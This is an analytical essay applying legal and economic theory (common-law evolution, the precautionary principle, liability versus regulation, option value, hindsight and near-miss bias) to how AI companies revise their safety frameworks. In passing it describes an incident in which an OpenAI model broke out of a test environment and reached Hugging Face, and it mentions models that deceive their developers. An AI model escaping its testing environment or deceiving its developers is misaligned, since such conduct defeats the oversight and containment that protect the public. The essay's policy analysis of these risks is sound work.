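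George Priest, also writing in 1977, did not need this requirement. He argued that inefficient rules cause larger losses, which give people more to fight over, so cases about those rules go to court more often. The law can then improve even if judges have no idea which rules are good. Suppose that courts reconsider a bad rule in 20% of years and a good one in 5%, and that judges decide by tossing a coin. Each year, a bad rule has a 10% chance of becoming good, and a good rule has a 2.5% chance of becoming bad. In the long run, the rule is good 10 ÷ (10 + 2.5) = 80% of the time.

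But if the judges in this example prefer the bad rule and choose it in 80% of cases, the chance of a switch is 4% a year in each direction, so the rule is good only half the time. Litigation still helps, since these judges would otherwise produce good rules just 20% of the time, but it doesn't make up for their bias. Even if judges choose by coin toss, the law never settles permanently on the good rule.

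Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer (2007) gave biased judges a more useful role in *The Evolution of Common Law*. In their model, an appeal judge who dislikes a precedent can "distinguish" it by finding a relevant difference between the old case and the new one, which takes some effort. For example, one judge might hold that owners of dangerous dogs must pay for bites, and another might make an exception for dogs on a lead. The second judge may only want to help dog owners, but the law now depends on a relevant fact that didn't matter before. Judges with different views push the law in different directions, so some of their biases cancel out while the added detail remains.

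Judge-made law improves on average, but only if judges disagree with one another and build on old decisions instead of discarding them. A judge who overrules a precedent throws away what was learned from the earlier case. Companies tend to revise their safety frameworks in this riskier way, by replacing the whole document. OpenAI's 2025 version, for example, dropped some obligations while adding others. To drop an old requirement, a court would normally have to explain why the reasons for it no longer applied.

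Rubin's survey describes several weaknesses that other economists soon found in the models. William Landes and Posner pointed out in 1979 that a failed challenge to a bad precedent can strengthen it. Gillian Hadfield argued in 1992 that existing rules influence which disputes arise and reach court, so even a judge who wants the best rule sees a biased sample of conduct. In the same year, Peter Aranson turned an argument like Hayek's against the courts, saying that a judge who seeks efficiency must make the same impossible calculations as a central planner.

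Jack Hirshleifer's 1982 objection is the most damaging to the comparison with companies. He showed that case law may come to favour whichever side can best organise and pay for lawsuits, whether or not the resulting rules are efficient. Rubin (1982), in *Common Law and Statute Law*, accepted the point and concluded that interest groups could use courts much as they use legislatures. Rubin and Martin Bailey later argued that lawyers who represent injured people had shaped modern American accident law in this way. By 1998 Rubin thought the models, including his own, had failed to explain why case law would be efficient, perhaps because it was less efficient than Posner believed.

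Todd Zywicki, a law professor at George Mason University, argued in 2002 that the explanation involved the courts as well as the litigants. English courts had once competed with one another for cases, and precedents were weaker, so a single bad one did less damage. On this account, the law improved under particular conditions and got worse when they disappeared. *Crafting Social Rules*, a paper from the Mercatus Center, goes further and rejects any general ranking of case law against statutes, because each can be made in many different ways.

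### Testing the theory on building disputes

In *The Evolution of a Legal Rule*, Niblett, Posner and Shleifer (2010) tested whether a real body of case law had improved as these theories predict. They studied how American courts applied the "economic loss rule" in construction disputes. Suppose a builder installs windows carelessly and they let in the rain. Under this rule, the owner cannot use accident law to recover the cost of refitting them, because the loss is purely financial, and must rely on the contract. If the rain also ruins the owner's furniture, the rule no longer blocks the claim.

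A good economic argument for the rule is that builders and their customers can agree in advance who will pay for what, and they know their own business better than a judge does. The construction industry was similar from state to state and changed little over the period, so if the courts were finding the best rule, their decisions should have become more alike.

The team read all 461 state appeal decisions it could find on the subject from 1970 to 2005. The court applied the rule and blocked the claim in about 63% of them. In about 25% it made an exception that nearly all states accept, such as one for fraud. In the remaining 12% it made an exception that most other courts reject, which the paper calls "idiosyncratic". If the law was converging on an efficient rule, these exceptions should have disappeared.

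They did become rarer for about 25 years, falling to about a tenth of cases by the mid-1990s, but then they became more common again. The paper notes that a version written ten years earlier would have concluded that the law had converged. It found nothing in the construction industry that explained the reversal.

State courts also differed from one another. Courts in Colorado allowed homeowners to sue careless builders under accident law, while those in neighbouring Utah refused. Among the states with the most cases, New York courts made exceptions in 16% of theirs and California courts in 53%. California's share was falling while Florida's was rising. The researchers could not explain the differences by a state's region, economic growth, method of choosing judges or judicial politics.

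Niblett and colleagues accept that they can't rule out that the idiosyncratic exceptions were sensible responses to facts missing from their data. But judges on the same court disagreed more often about these exceptions, with a dissent in 19% of cases against 9% for the accepted exceptions. Courts weren't responding to new arguments either, since they were mostly adopting exceptions that other courts had already considered and rejected. Sympathy for weaker parties may have played some part, but the evidence is thin. Courts made idiosyncratic exceptions in 18% of cases where a weak party, such as a homeowner, sued a strong one, and in 7% where both were strong, but they made them just as often when a strong party sued a weak one.

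Experience did reduce idiosyncratic exceptions. States with more cases made fewer of them, and in states with more than ten cases, the first ten decisions contained more than the later ones. But experience didn't stop the reversal. About three-quarters of the decisions that made idiosyncratic exceptions from 1997 onward came from states with ten or more cases in the sample.

This seriously weakens the idea that rules improve automatically as cases accumulate, but it covers only one doctrine, on the disputed border between contract and accident law. Courts still followed the rule and its accepted exceptions in 88% of cases, so the law was far from random. The paper also has no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether 50 state legislatures would have agreed any better. Florida's legislature added exceptions of its own.

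For safety frameworks, the most useful lesson may be that court decisions followed a misleading trend for 25 years. Frameworks date only from 2023, so a few years of revisions in the same direction are weak evidence of where they will end up. Old cases are also harder to learn from in AI than in construction, because the models keep changing. A lesson from an incident with a weak model may be out of date before a second incident can confirm it.

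### A company as its own judge

Even this imperfect kind of learning depended on opposing parties arguing many disputes before independent judges, who published reasons that bound later courts. A company revising its own framework has only some of these conditions.

AI companies have many cases of some kinds and very few of others. People try to misuse chatbots every day, so a company can quickly learn which filters fail. These cases are also frequent and similar enough that, by Kaplow's reasoning, it soon becomes worthwhile to turn their lessons into detailed rules. Serious escapes from a test environment are much rarer, and a catastrophe that has never happened provides no cases to learn from. A company that has had two or three escapes is like a court hearing its first ten cases, when the courts in the Niblett study were most erratic. Frederick Schauer, a legal philosopher, has warned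 that one vivid case can also mislead the person who makes a rule from it.

Framework revisions mostly lack opposing parties. Safety staff may argue with product teams, but both work for the same chief executive. Hugging Face had no right to argue for a stricter rule before OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. A company takes part in every revision of its framework, while most of the people an incident harms are involved only once. Rubin's model predicts that rules made under these conditions will drift toward the interests of the party with a lasting interest in them. Governments, large customers and groups such as METR also have a lasting interest and can push back, but they can't make a company hear their case as a plaintiff can make a court hear one.

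No independent judge decides the outcome either. At OpenAI, the company's leaders decide, and its board oversees them. They may be conscientious, and they understand the technology better than most judges would, but they are deciding how much to restrict their own company.

A court's opinion normally sets out the facts, answers the losing side's arguments and includes any dissent. Without the dissents, Niblett and colleagues would have had much less evidence that the new exceptions were controversial. Companies publish some of their reasons, but they choose which facts about an incident to release and rarely publish the objections of staff who lost the argument. New laws on incident reporting will bring out some of the facts, but a report need not explain why the company chose one remedy over another.

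Binding precedent is the weakest of all. Ordinary practice doesn't oblige a company to treat this year's decision as a reason to decide the same way next year. It can drop a safeguard adopted after an incident once people stop paying attention. A framework that required the company to record each decision publicly and explain any departure from it would be closer to case law, and would still let the company correct its mistakes. Hayek's point that case law can run into blind alleys suggests that strict precedent would suit such a young technology poorly.

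An anticipatory revision falls short of a code in other ways. A legislature can bind every company at once, so none loses business by being careful, whereas a company binds only itself. The drafters of a code usually don't know who will win or lose under it, while a company that writes a threshold often knows which of its models is about to reach it. Courts apply the code independently of those who wrote it, and the legislature has to vote in public to change it, much as Bentham wanted. Germany's drafters also had centuries of decided cases and scholarship to work from, and no company has anything comparable for engineered pathogens or for models that deceive their developers.

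Companies have an advantage over judges and legislators because they can create cases on purpose. They can pay experts to attack their safeguards, or put a model in a simulated network and watch what it does. They can repeat a test after changing a rule, and study dangers that no real dispute has yet revealed. This only partly answers Hadfield's worry about biased samples, because companies choose the tests, and OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face through a weakness that OpenAI's planned tests had not been designed to examine.

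## The precautionary principle and economic models of acting before harm

A company can test its models before anyone gets hurt, but tests rarely show how likely a catastrophe is. The company must then decide how much to spend guarding against a danger that may not exist. Environmental lawyers faced the same problem with pesticides and greenhouse gases. They responded with the precautionary principle, which in its various forms holds that lack of proof of harm is no reason to put off protective action. Economists have tried to work out when such action is worth its cost.

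### Weak and strong versions

The best-known weak version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. They can still reject measures that cost too much.

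The *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), which came out of a meeting of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists in Wisconsin, is stronger. It covers any threat of harm to health or the environment and places the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity. Whether they can meet that burden depends on what they have to prove, because a developer may be able to show that a new technology is probably safe, but nobody can show that it will never cause damage.

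In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) borrows a finer classification of the principle from fellow legal scholar Richard Stewart. The mildest version is only that uncertainty shouldn't prevent regulation. Another calls for a margin of safety below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm. A stricter one requires the best available protective technology unless the developer can show no appreciable risk, and the strictest bans the activity unless the developer can show the same.

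AI safety frameworks contain traces of all four. OpenAI promises to halt development of a Critical model until it has worked out the safeguards, which is close to a ban but applies only once the model has reached the threshold. Companies have also shifted the burden of proof in practice. A company that adds safeguards because its tests "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability is treating the model as dangerous until it can show otherwise.

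### Sunstein's objection and two replies

Sunstein accepts the weak version of the precautionary principle. He considers it almost a truism, but a useful one because some people do demand certainty. In a 1998 poll, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that the country should take no costly steps on global warming until it was sure the problem was real. Sunstein would match the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify more research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify informing the public, and even stronger evidence might justify controls.

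Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. Requiring long tests of new medicines protects patients from bad drugs but keeps good ones from people who need them. Banning nuclear power may mean burning more coal. A strict limit on arsenic in drinking water may be so expensive that local suppliers close and people dig private wells, where the water can be worse. In each case, both acting and not acting carry some risk of serious harm, so a principle that prohibits taking such risks prohibits both. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they consider only one of the risks.

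The same thing happens with a model that is good at hacking. A strong precautionary principle would require the company to withhold the model because attackers could use it, but would also forbid withholding it because doing so may, as Saxe argued, hurt defenders more than attackers.

The objection is weaker if the principle applies only to some risks. Sunstein himself later proposed such a version, the Anti-Catastrophe Principle, in *Laws of Fear* (2005). It allows regulators to take special precautions against a catastrophe even when they can't say how probable it is, but they still have to consider what the precautions cost and whether they create other catastrophic risks. The principle would cover an engineered pandemic but not most everyday complaints about chatbots. Opponents of a pause in AI development can also describe a catastrophe that the pause might cause, such as a less careful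 developer taking the lead, so regulators would still have to judge which scenarios are credible.

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), the philosopher Daniel Steel argues that each version of the principle must specify three things: how much evidence is needed, how bad the harm must be, and what precaution to take. He also requires precautions to be proportional, which means they must be consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the same version of the principle, with the same standard of evidence, doesn't also recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing the less costly of the consistent precautions.

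Suppose a company's precautionary rule is to delay a model's release until safeguards are ready if there is a scientifically plausible way for the model to contribute to thousands of deaths. Delaying a model that can help a novice make a pathogen is probably consistent with this rule, because it is hard to describe an equally plausible way in which a few months' delay would kill thousands. Delaying a model that is good at hacking may not be, since the delay might leave hospitals and power grids open to attack. The company could then look for a precaution that addresses the risks of both release and delay, such as giving defenders access first.

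Steel's answer to the charge of paralysis is logically convincing, but someone still has to make the hardest judgement, which is how much evidence to require. If the standard is low, there will be a plausible case that almost any precaution could itself lead to disaster.

### Shavell's comparison of regulation and liability

Economists have approached the question through accident law. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), which appeared in a law journal in 1984 and became a standard reference, compares two ways of controlling a risk. Regulation requires people to take certain precautions before any harm occurs, while liability makes them pay for harm afterwards. Shavell asks whether to intervene in advance at all, whereas Kaplow's model of rules and standards concerns how much detail to settle in advance.

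Liability is imposed after harm occurs, but its main purpose is to change behaviour beforehand. A company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has good reason to look for dangers early, so it would revise its framework before an incident without being told to. Shavell's comparison largely concerns what can weaken that expectation.

He set out the mathematics in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). Let *x* be what a company spends on care, *a*(*x*) the chance of an accident, which falls as spending rises, and *h* the harm an accident would do. The best level of care for society minimises the total of precautions and expected harm, *x* + *a*(*x*)·*h*. But a company can't pay more than its assets, *w*, and victims successfully sue it only with some probability, *s*. It therefore minimises

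*x* + *a*(*x*) · *s* · min(*h*, *w*).

Suppose a catastrophe would do $300 billion of harm, the company could pay $60 billion, and there is a 50% chance that a court would make it pay. Its expected bill after a catastrophe is $30 billion, a tenth of the harm. If the chance of a catastrophe falls exponentially with safety spending *x*, so that *a*(*x*) = *e*^(−*kx*), the company stops spending when another dollar would reduce its expected payments by only one dollar. At that point, the chance of a catastrophe is 1/(*k* × $30 billion), ten times as high as the company would accept if it expected to pay for all the harm.

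Few companies could pay in full for the harms that frameworks cover, so ability to pay is a serious problem. Insurance can help if the insurer can see how careful the company is, because it can then charge more for poor precautions. If the insurer can't see this, insurance may make matters worse, since the company no longer bears the cost of its own carelessness. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that insurers can control a company's behaviour only as far as the company's liability extends.

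Shavell (2008) points out in *Liability for Accidents* that a tax on expected harm also avoids the problem of limited assets. If a large AI company had a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $300 billion of harm, its tax would be $300 million a year, which it could pay. But the government would need to know the probability, and Narayanan and Kapoor criticize forecasts of AI catastrophe on the grounds that nobody knows it.

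A company may also avoid being sued, or the harm may be hard to trace to it. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that liability is hard to assign partly because AI systems are opaque and involve many parties. When someone has misused a model, the developer might also argue that the user, by breaking through the model's restrictions, broke the chain of causation between developer and victim, according to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026). The paper would allow this defence only when the attack was sophisticated, since otherwise a company could keep its safeguards weak and still rely on it.

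The Hugging Face breach was easy to trace because OpenAI identified its own models as the cause. After a biological attack, investigators might never learn which model the attacker had consulted, or whether its advice had made any difference. Under some legal reforms, courts would presume that an AI system was defective unless the developer showed otherwise. Courts could also raise damages to make up for harm that companies aren't held liable for. If companies pay for only half the harm they cause, doubling the damages restores the right incentive. Higher damages have no effect when the company couldn't have paid the original sum.

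Most accident law also gives companies too little reason to limit how much of an activity they carry on. Under the usual rule of negligence, a company pays only if it took less care than a court thinks it should have, so a company that meets the standard pays nothing for the harm that still occurs. Shavell shows that this is a general weakness of negligence. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that proposals such as SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, would apply this rule when customers misuse a model to harm others. An AI company could therefore take proper care with every model and still develop or release models too quickly.

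Shavell's strongest argument for liability is that companies often know more than regulators about the risks of their activities. He gives the example of someone cutting down a tree in their garden, where no public authority could know how likely the tree is to hit the neighbour's garage. A regulator who can't tell low-risk from high-risk activities has to set one standard for all of them, which is too strict for some and too lax for others. AI companies likewise know much more than governments about how they trained a model and what it did in tests.

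But a company may not know how much damage a given ability could do. Governments have secret intelligence about weapons programmes and foreign hackers, and they can collect incident reports from many companies. Shavell extended his model to cover a regulator who knows something about the risk that companies don't. If the danger is much greater than companies believe, regulation works better than the threat of lawsuits, which can't make a company guard against a risk it has underestimated. This is close to what happened at OpenAI, which had underestimated the model that broke out. Shavell's model doesn't cover cases where neither companies nor governments know how large the risk is, which may be true of some future abilities.

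Liability also tends to cost less to administer than regulation, because courts act only after harm has occurred, whereas a regulator has to check companies that would never have harmed anyone. In *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, Shavell argues that courts can also examine behaviour in more detail because they have fewer cases. Lawsuits are still expensive. Shavell's 2008 survey cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar that reaches a victim.

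This advantage matters less for the most capable AI models. Only a few companies make them, and each releases a handful a year, so checking every one costs little compared with the damage from a catastrophe. It matters much more for the millions of ordinary ways people use chatbots, which no regulator could inspect in advance.

Catastrophic harms favour rules written beforehand, because the companies responsible may be unable to pay for the damage or may never be sued. The main argument against such rules is that companies know their own models better than regulators do. For smaller, traceable harms, liability looks better. Shavell found that using both methods is usually best. In his numerical example, companies could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, and a regulator relying on rules alone should make each of them spend $86.12 on care. If the companies have $80,000 in assets and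 face a 90% chance of being sued, the regulator can lower the requirement to $70, because the threat of liability makes most of them spend more than that anyway. If they have $60,000 and face a 50% chance, the requirement has to stay at $86.12, and liability adds no benefit.

In Shavell's model, the less a company expects to pay for harm, the stricter the rules it faces in advance should be. The model also gives a reason not to rely on voluntary frameworks for the worst dangers, since a company that would bear only a tenth of the loss has too little incentive to write a strict framework. Concern for its reputation, or for the people it might harm, may still lead it to do more than the model predicts.

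### The value of keeping an option open

Shavell's model leaves out the possibility of learning more before deciding. Economists began to study this in the 1970s with decisions about whether to develop wild land. Preserving a valley leaves open the option of building on it later, while building on it can't be undone. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can be a reason to restrict irreversible development. Claude Henry independently reached a similar result the same year. The OECD defines the resulting "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

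Publishing a model's weights is a good example, because the company can't take back the copies that people have downloaded. Suppose publication would bring $100 million in benefits if the model is harmless, which is 90% likely, and cause $700 million of damage if it is dangerous. On average, publishing now gains 0.9 × $100 million − 0.1 × $700 million = $20 million. Waiting a year would reduce the benefit by $15 million.

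If the company expects to learn nothing during the year, waiting is a mistake because it lowers the average gain to 0.9 × $85 million − 0.1 × $700 million = $6.5 million. But if research during the year will show whether the model is dangerous, the company can publish the model only if it is harmless, and the average gain from waiting is 0.9 × $85 million = $76.5 million. The information is worth $70 million, the difference between the two results of waiting, and it changes the better choice from publishing now to waiting.

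Here the prospect of learning supports caution, because the company can reverse only the cautious choice. But precautions can be irreversible too. The OECD gives the example of equipment with only one use, such as a fishing fleet. Charles Kolstad made the same point about pollution controls. If a factory installs expensive filters and the pollution turns out to be harmless, the factory can't get its money back. By the reasoning in the publication example, a company that expects to learn more soon should hesitate before making such an investment.

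Some AI safeguards are easier to reverse than others. A company can easily remove a new clause from a framework, and it can stop running an evaluation at any time. A secure data centre built for one kind of threat is much harder to repurpose. Delaying a model that helps doctors may also cause irreversible losses, because some patients will die before it is released. Irreversibility therefore favours early action most clearly when the precaution is easy to undo and the harm isn't, as with keeping weights private while tests continue.

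A clause that is easy to remove is also easy to drop when it becomes inconvenient. Making it harder to remove would reduce its option value.

### When expecting to learn more justifies caution

*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) showed that the prospect of better science can favor either acting early or waiting, even when the danger builds up over time. The paper models people who enjoy using a substance that may turn out to be toxic. The damage depends on how much they have used in total, as it does with greenhouse gases in the air or asbestos in the lungs.

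The researchers compared two economies that face the same risk from a substance today. In one, scientists will learn more about its toxicity before people decide how much to use in future, while in the other they will learn nothing new. The researchers asked which economy should use less of the substance now.

Better information later gives people a reason to use more now, because they can cut back sharply if the news is bad. The researchers call this "learn then act". But people who plan to adjust to the news also face a more variable future, since they may use a lot after good news and very little after bad news. Being cautious now helps them prepare for that, which supports acting first and learning afterwards.

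Which effect is larger depends on people's attitudes to risk. If *v* is the value people place on different amounts of wealth, their risk aversion is −*v*″/*v*′, which measures how strongly they dislike uncertainty. Their prudence is −*v*‴/*v*″, which measures how much more they save when their future becomes less certain. Gollier and colleagues proved that better information justifies more caution now only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion.

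For one common family of value functions, risk aversion at wealth *y* is *γ*/*y* and prudence is (*γ* + 1)/*y*, where a higher *γ* means that extra money loses its value faster as people get richer. The condition that prudence is more than twice risk aversion becomes *γ* + 1 > 2*γ*, or *γ* < 1. If *γ* is 0.5, prudence is three times risk aversion, and expecting to learn more is a reason to use less now. If *γ* is 2, prudence is one and a half times risk aversion, and expecting to learn more is a reason to use more now. Economists often assume values of *γ* above 1, so the condition is demanding, although Gollier and colleagues consider it plausible.

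Adding a constraint that made past use irreversible didn't change the basic condition in their model, so the result is less favourable to precaution than Arrow and Fisher's work suggests. The results differ because the valley developer must either keep an option or lose it, while people using a toxic substance can partly make up for early excess by using less later.

Some AI risks resemble the substance. For instance, the more hospitals and banks depend on one model, the more harm a hidden flaw in it could do, but they could reduce that dependence if they learned of a problem. Other AI risks are more like the valley, because nobody can undo the theft of a model's weights by being more careful afterwards. Expecting to know more in two years is a good reason to hold back when a risk is like the valley, but it may equally be a reason to go ahead when the risk is like the substance.

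### A break-even calculation

These considerations become easier to compare with numbers. Suppose a company is deciding whether to add a rule to its framework against a danger that has never caused an incident. Let *p* be the chance that the hazard is real, *q* the yearly chance of an event if it is, and *n* the chance that the event is only a near miss. Let *m* be the chance that a rule written early misses the real danger. The rule costs *c* a year, and a harmful event causes a loss of *L*. Acting early pays when

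*p* · *q* · (1 − *n*) · (1 − *m*) · *L* > *c*.

The left side is the loss the rule prevents in an average year. For example, a hazard might have a 10% chance of being real, with a 30% chance of an event each year. If no events are near misses and the rule has a 50% chance of missing the danger, the rule prevents 0.1 × 0.3 × 1 × 0.5 = 1.5% of *L* each year. If the rule costs $20 million a year, it pays for itself when *L* is more than about $1.33 billion.

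The case for acting early is weaker if most events are near misses. With *n* at 0.8, the break-even loss rises to about $6.7 billion. The table shows the effect of changing the other guesses as well.

| *p* (hazard is real) | *n* (event is a near miss) | *m* (rule misses the danger) | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 50% | $1.33 billion |
| 10% | 80% | 50% | $6.7 billion |
| 10% | 80% | 90% | $33 billion |
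| 1% | 80% | 50% | $67 billion |
| 0.1% | 80% | 50% | $667 billion |

For a loss of hundreds of billions of dollars, the rule is worthwhile in the first four rows, even though in the fourth there is a 99% chance that it guards against nothing. The last row is harder to judge, because if forecasters' estimates of *p* differ by orders of magnitude, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, two reasonable people could use this formula and disagree about a catastrophic risk. The history of other industries can suggest how often precautionary rules prove needless, but it can't supply *p* for a particular AI danger.

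The formula also leaves out what a company may learn from a near miss, which could help it write a better rule. This learning is the main attraction of waiting, and a rough calculation for the second row shows how much it could matter. The calculation assumes that a company that waits will write a perfect rule, at the same yearly cost, straight after the first event, whether harmful or a near miss. Over five years, an event happens with 83% probability if the hazard is real, and one event in five is harmful. The early rule prevents half of the expected loss from that first event, or about 0.83% of *L* after allowing for the 10% chance that the hazard is real. It costs about $96 million more than waiting, so the break-even loss is about $11.5 billion instead of $6.7 billion. In this case, even perfect learning less than doubles the loss that justifies acting early.

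The example compares the rule's cost with everyone's losses, but the company may count only its own. If it expects to pay for a tenth of the harm, its private break-even loss in the second row is $67 billion. A company could therefore reject a rule that is clearly worthwhile for society without miscalculating.

The formula does not account for people's dislike of large losses either. Sunstein notes that most people would rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1% chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble costs only $19.80 on average. Anyone with the same dislike of catastrophic losses would pay for the rule at a somewhat lower loss than the table suggests. The formula also assigns no value to a rule that misses its target but happens to protect against something else, as Karnofsky expects good security for model weights to do.

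Other omissions make early action look better than it is. The rule might create new risks, such as leaving defenders without a useful model, and its cost might grow if staff and customers come to depend on it. Staff might also ignore the rule. If they follow it only half the time, regardless of urgency, it prevents half as much harm and the break-even loss doubles. If they ignore it mainly when a launch is urgent, it may prevent much less than half, because the danger is likely to be greatest during an urgent launch of a new and more capable model.

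## Experiments on how people judge risk after accidents and near misses

The break-even formula requires probabilities that people have to estimate, and psychologists have measured how much an accident changes those estimates. Their experiments matter for revising a framework after an accident, when people may demand the wrong rule, and for revising it before one, when people who have never seen an accident may refuse a good rule.

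### How one case can shape a general rule

Schauer (2006) argues in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* that judges who make a rule while deciding a case tend to treat that case as typical. A good rule has to suit all the future disputes it will cover, but the dispute in the courtroom comes to mind most easily. Psychologists call this the availability heuristic, in which people judge how common something is by how easily they can recall an example. Someone who buys insurance a week after a hurricane will probably expect more hurricanes over the next ten years than someone who bought it a week before, although the real risk is the same. The first case also acts as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little, and knowing about this effect doesn't reliably prevent it.

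Judges also have to decide who wins, and Schauer thinks this pressure leads them to choose whichever rule gives the right result in the current case, even if it will give wrong results in later ones. He notes that agencies and private associations also often make rules in response to a single event, as a company does when it revises its framework after a breach.

Rachlinski (2006), in *Bottom-Up versus Top-Down Lawmaking*, accepts the psychology but doubts that legislatures do better. His main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, that stood on thousands of barrels of chemical waste. In the late 1970s the waste leaked into gardens and basements, and Congress responded with a law on abandoned waste sites nationwide. The law could make anyone who had left waste at a site or owned the land pay for the clean-up, however careful they had been.

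That suited Love Canal, where a single company had dumped the waste and could pay for the clean-up, and many families lived nearby. At many other sites, some of the companies responsible were insolvent, so the rest had to pay too much. The strict clean-up standards were also wasteful on land where nobody lived. Rachlinski compares this to a statistical model that fits one data set so closely that it predicts new data badly. He thinks courts are less prone to the mistake because they can order only a few kinds of remedy and must revisit the subject when new cases arise.

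A company is more like Congress in this respect, since it can write whatever rule it wants and doesn't have to reconsider it when a new case comes up. If a model escaped during a hacking test, for example, the company might tighten its rules for hacking tests and leave the same weakness in ordinary training.

Most of the research that Schauer cites is about how people estimate risks, not how they write rules. Rachlinski describes an experiment by Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon that is closer to rule-writing. Participants had to decide whether a man was liable for a message on an internet bulletin board, which depended partly on whether such boards are like newspapers. Some participants read flattering evidence about the man's character and others read unflattering evidence. This changed their verdicts and also their answers to the general question of whether bulletin boards are like newspapers.

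In *Judges as Rulemakers*, a reply to Schauer, Emily Sherwin finds his warning about bias persuasive but perhaps too harsh on case law. Judges compare each new case with older ones, which can correct the impression a single case leaves, but AI companies still have few serious incidents to compare.

### How an outcome changes the judgement of a decision

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked people to read about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and say how likely each of four outcomes had been. Participants who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average. Those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to think that whatever happened was likely all along.

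Outcome bias is a related tendency to judge a decision by its result, even when the odds are known. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in 1988 with cases such as a doctor who recommends a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. Participants rated the decision as worse if the patient died, although the doctor knew the same facts in both versions. A team led by Gilad Feldman in Hong Kong has since repeated experiments from both papers with several hundred participants each, and found the biases again.

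*Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) reports the experiment closest to the choice between revising a framework before an incident and revising it after one. Kamin and Rachlinski played a 30-minute recording with slides to 76 Stanford undergraduates. One group heard a planning committee discuss whether the city of Duluth should pay someone to watch a new drawbridge in winter, in case ice or loose boats blocked the river and caused a flood. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do $1 million of damage, so the students were to approve the post only if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%.

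Other students heard the same evidence as a trial. In their version, the city had decided not to hire an operator, a flood had damaged a bakery in the bridge's first winter, and the bakery's owner was suing. The students had to say whether the city should have hired an operator, given only what it knew at the time.

Of the 25 students who judged the precaution before the flood, 6 (24%) wanted it. Of the 51 who judged it afterward, 29 (57%) thought the city should have taken it. With groups this small, the true gap could be from about 11 to 54 percentage points, but it is unlikely to be due to chance. In the trial version, the judge also warned about half of the students about hindsight and asked them to imagine how events might have gone differently. This made almost no difference, with 56% of them holding the city liable, compared with 58% of the others.

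The experiment doesn't show which group judged the risk correctly. The evidence seems to favour the students who judged beforehand, because the river had reached dangerous levels in only 5 of the previous 60 years, about 8%, and a flood probably also required something to get stuck under the bridge. But Kamin and Rachlinski raise the possibility that people have a "foresight bias" and underestimate dangers that have not yet happened. If this bias is common, a company that revises its safety framework only in response to forecasts will tend to do too little.

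The students in the trial were supposed to ignore the flood, because the law judges people by what they could have known beforehand. But a company deciding what to do next should take the flood into account. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, argues that an outcome can be evidence of how large the risk was.

Suppose the city had thought it equally likely that the yearly chance of a flood was 2% or 14%. The average is 8%, so it would have been right not to hire an operator. A flood in the first winter is seven times as likely if the higher figure is correct. After such a flood, the probability that the higher figure is correct rises from 50% to 87.5%, and the average yearly chance of another flood rises to 12.5%. The city should now hire the operator, but its first decision was still reasonable. The less a company knew about a danger beforehand, the more one incident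 should change its estimate. Schauer's hurricane is therefore a poor guide to AI, because insurers have long records of hurricanes and nobody has such a record of models escaping from tests.

A company can therefore have good reason to tighten its framework after an incident even if the old version was not careless. Reviewers who assume it was careless may punish staff for a sensible decision that turned out badly. Written forecasts from before the incident would help, because reviewers could check what people had expected instead of relying on memory. Some earlier experiments also reduced hindsight bias by making participants write down reasons why events might have turned out differently, which is more demanding than the judge's request to imagine them.

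### When people treat a near miss as a success

Hindsight makes people judge decisions more harshly after a disaster, but they may become more relaxed after a near miss. For *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate the manager of a fictional space mission who had cut corners under time pressure. In one version the mission succeeded, in another it failed, and in a third a design flaw caused a problem but the spacecraft survived by luck. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and much lower after the failure.

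In a second experiment, participants were in charge of a rover on Mars and had to decide whether to drive on. The forecast gave a 95% chance of a dust storm, and a storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels, so driving meant a 38% chance of losing the rover. Some participants also read that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged, but the instructions were otherwise identical. About three-quarters of the participants who read this chose to drive, compared with 13% of those who did not.

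Some of this confidence may have been reasonable. If each storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels, the rover would survive three storms only about 22% of the time (0.6³), so surviving all three is some evidence that the forecast overstated the risk. Dillon and Tinsley attribute the confidence to participants feeling safer, even though the stated odds were the same.

A near miss can make people more or less cautious, depending on how they interpret it. In experiments on hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling that Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin published in 2012, people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen took more risks afterwards, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. The pattern held among people with different amounts of real experience of the hazards. Schneier on Security's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*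 (2015) discusses the experiments.

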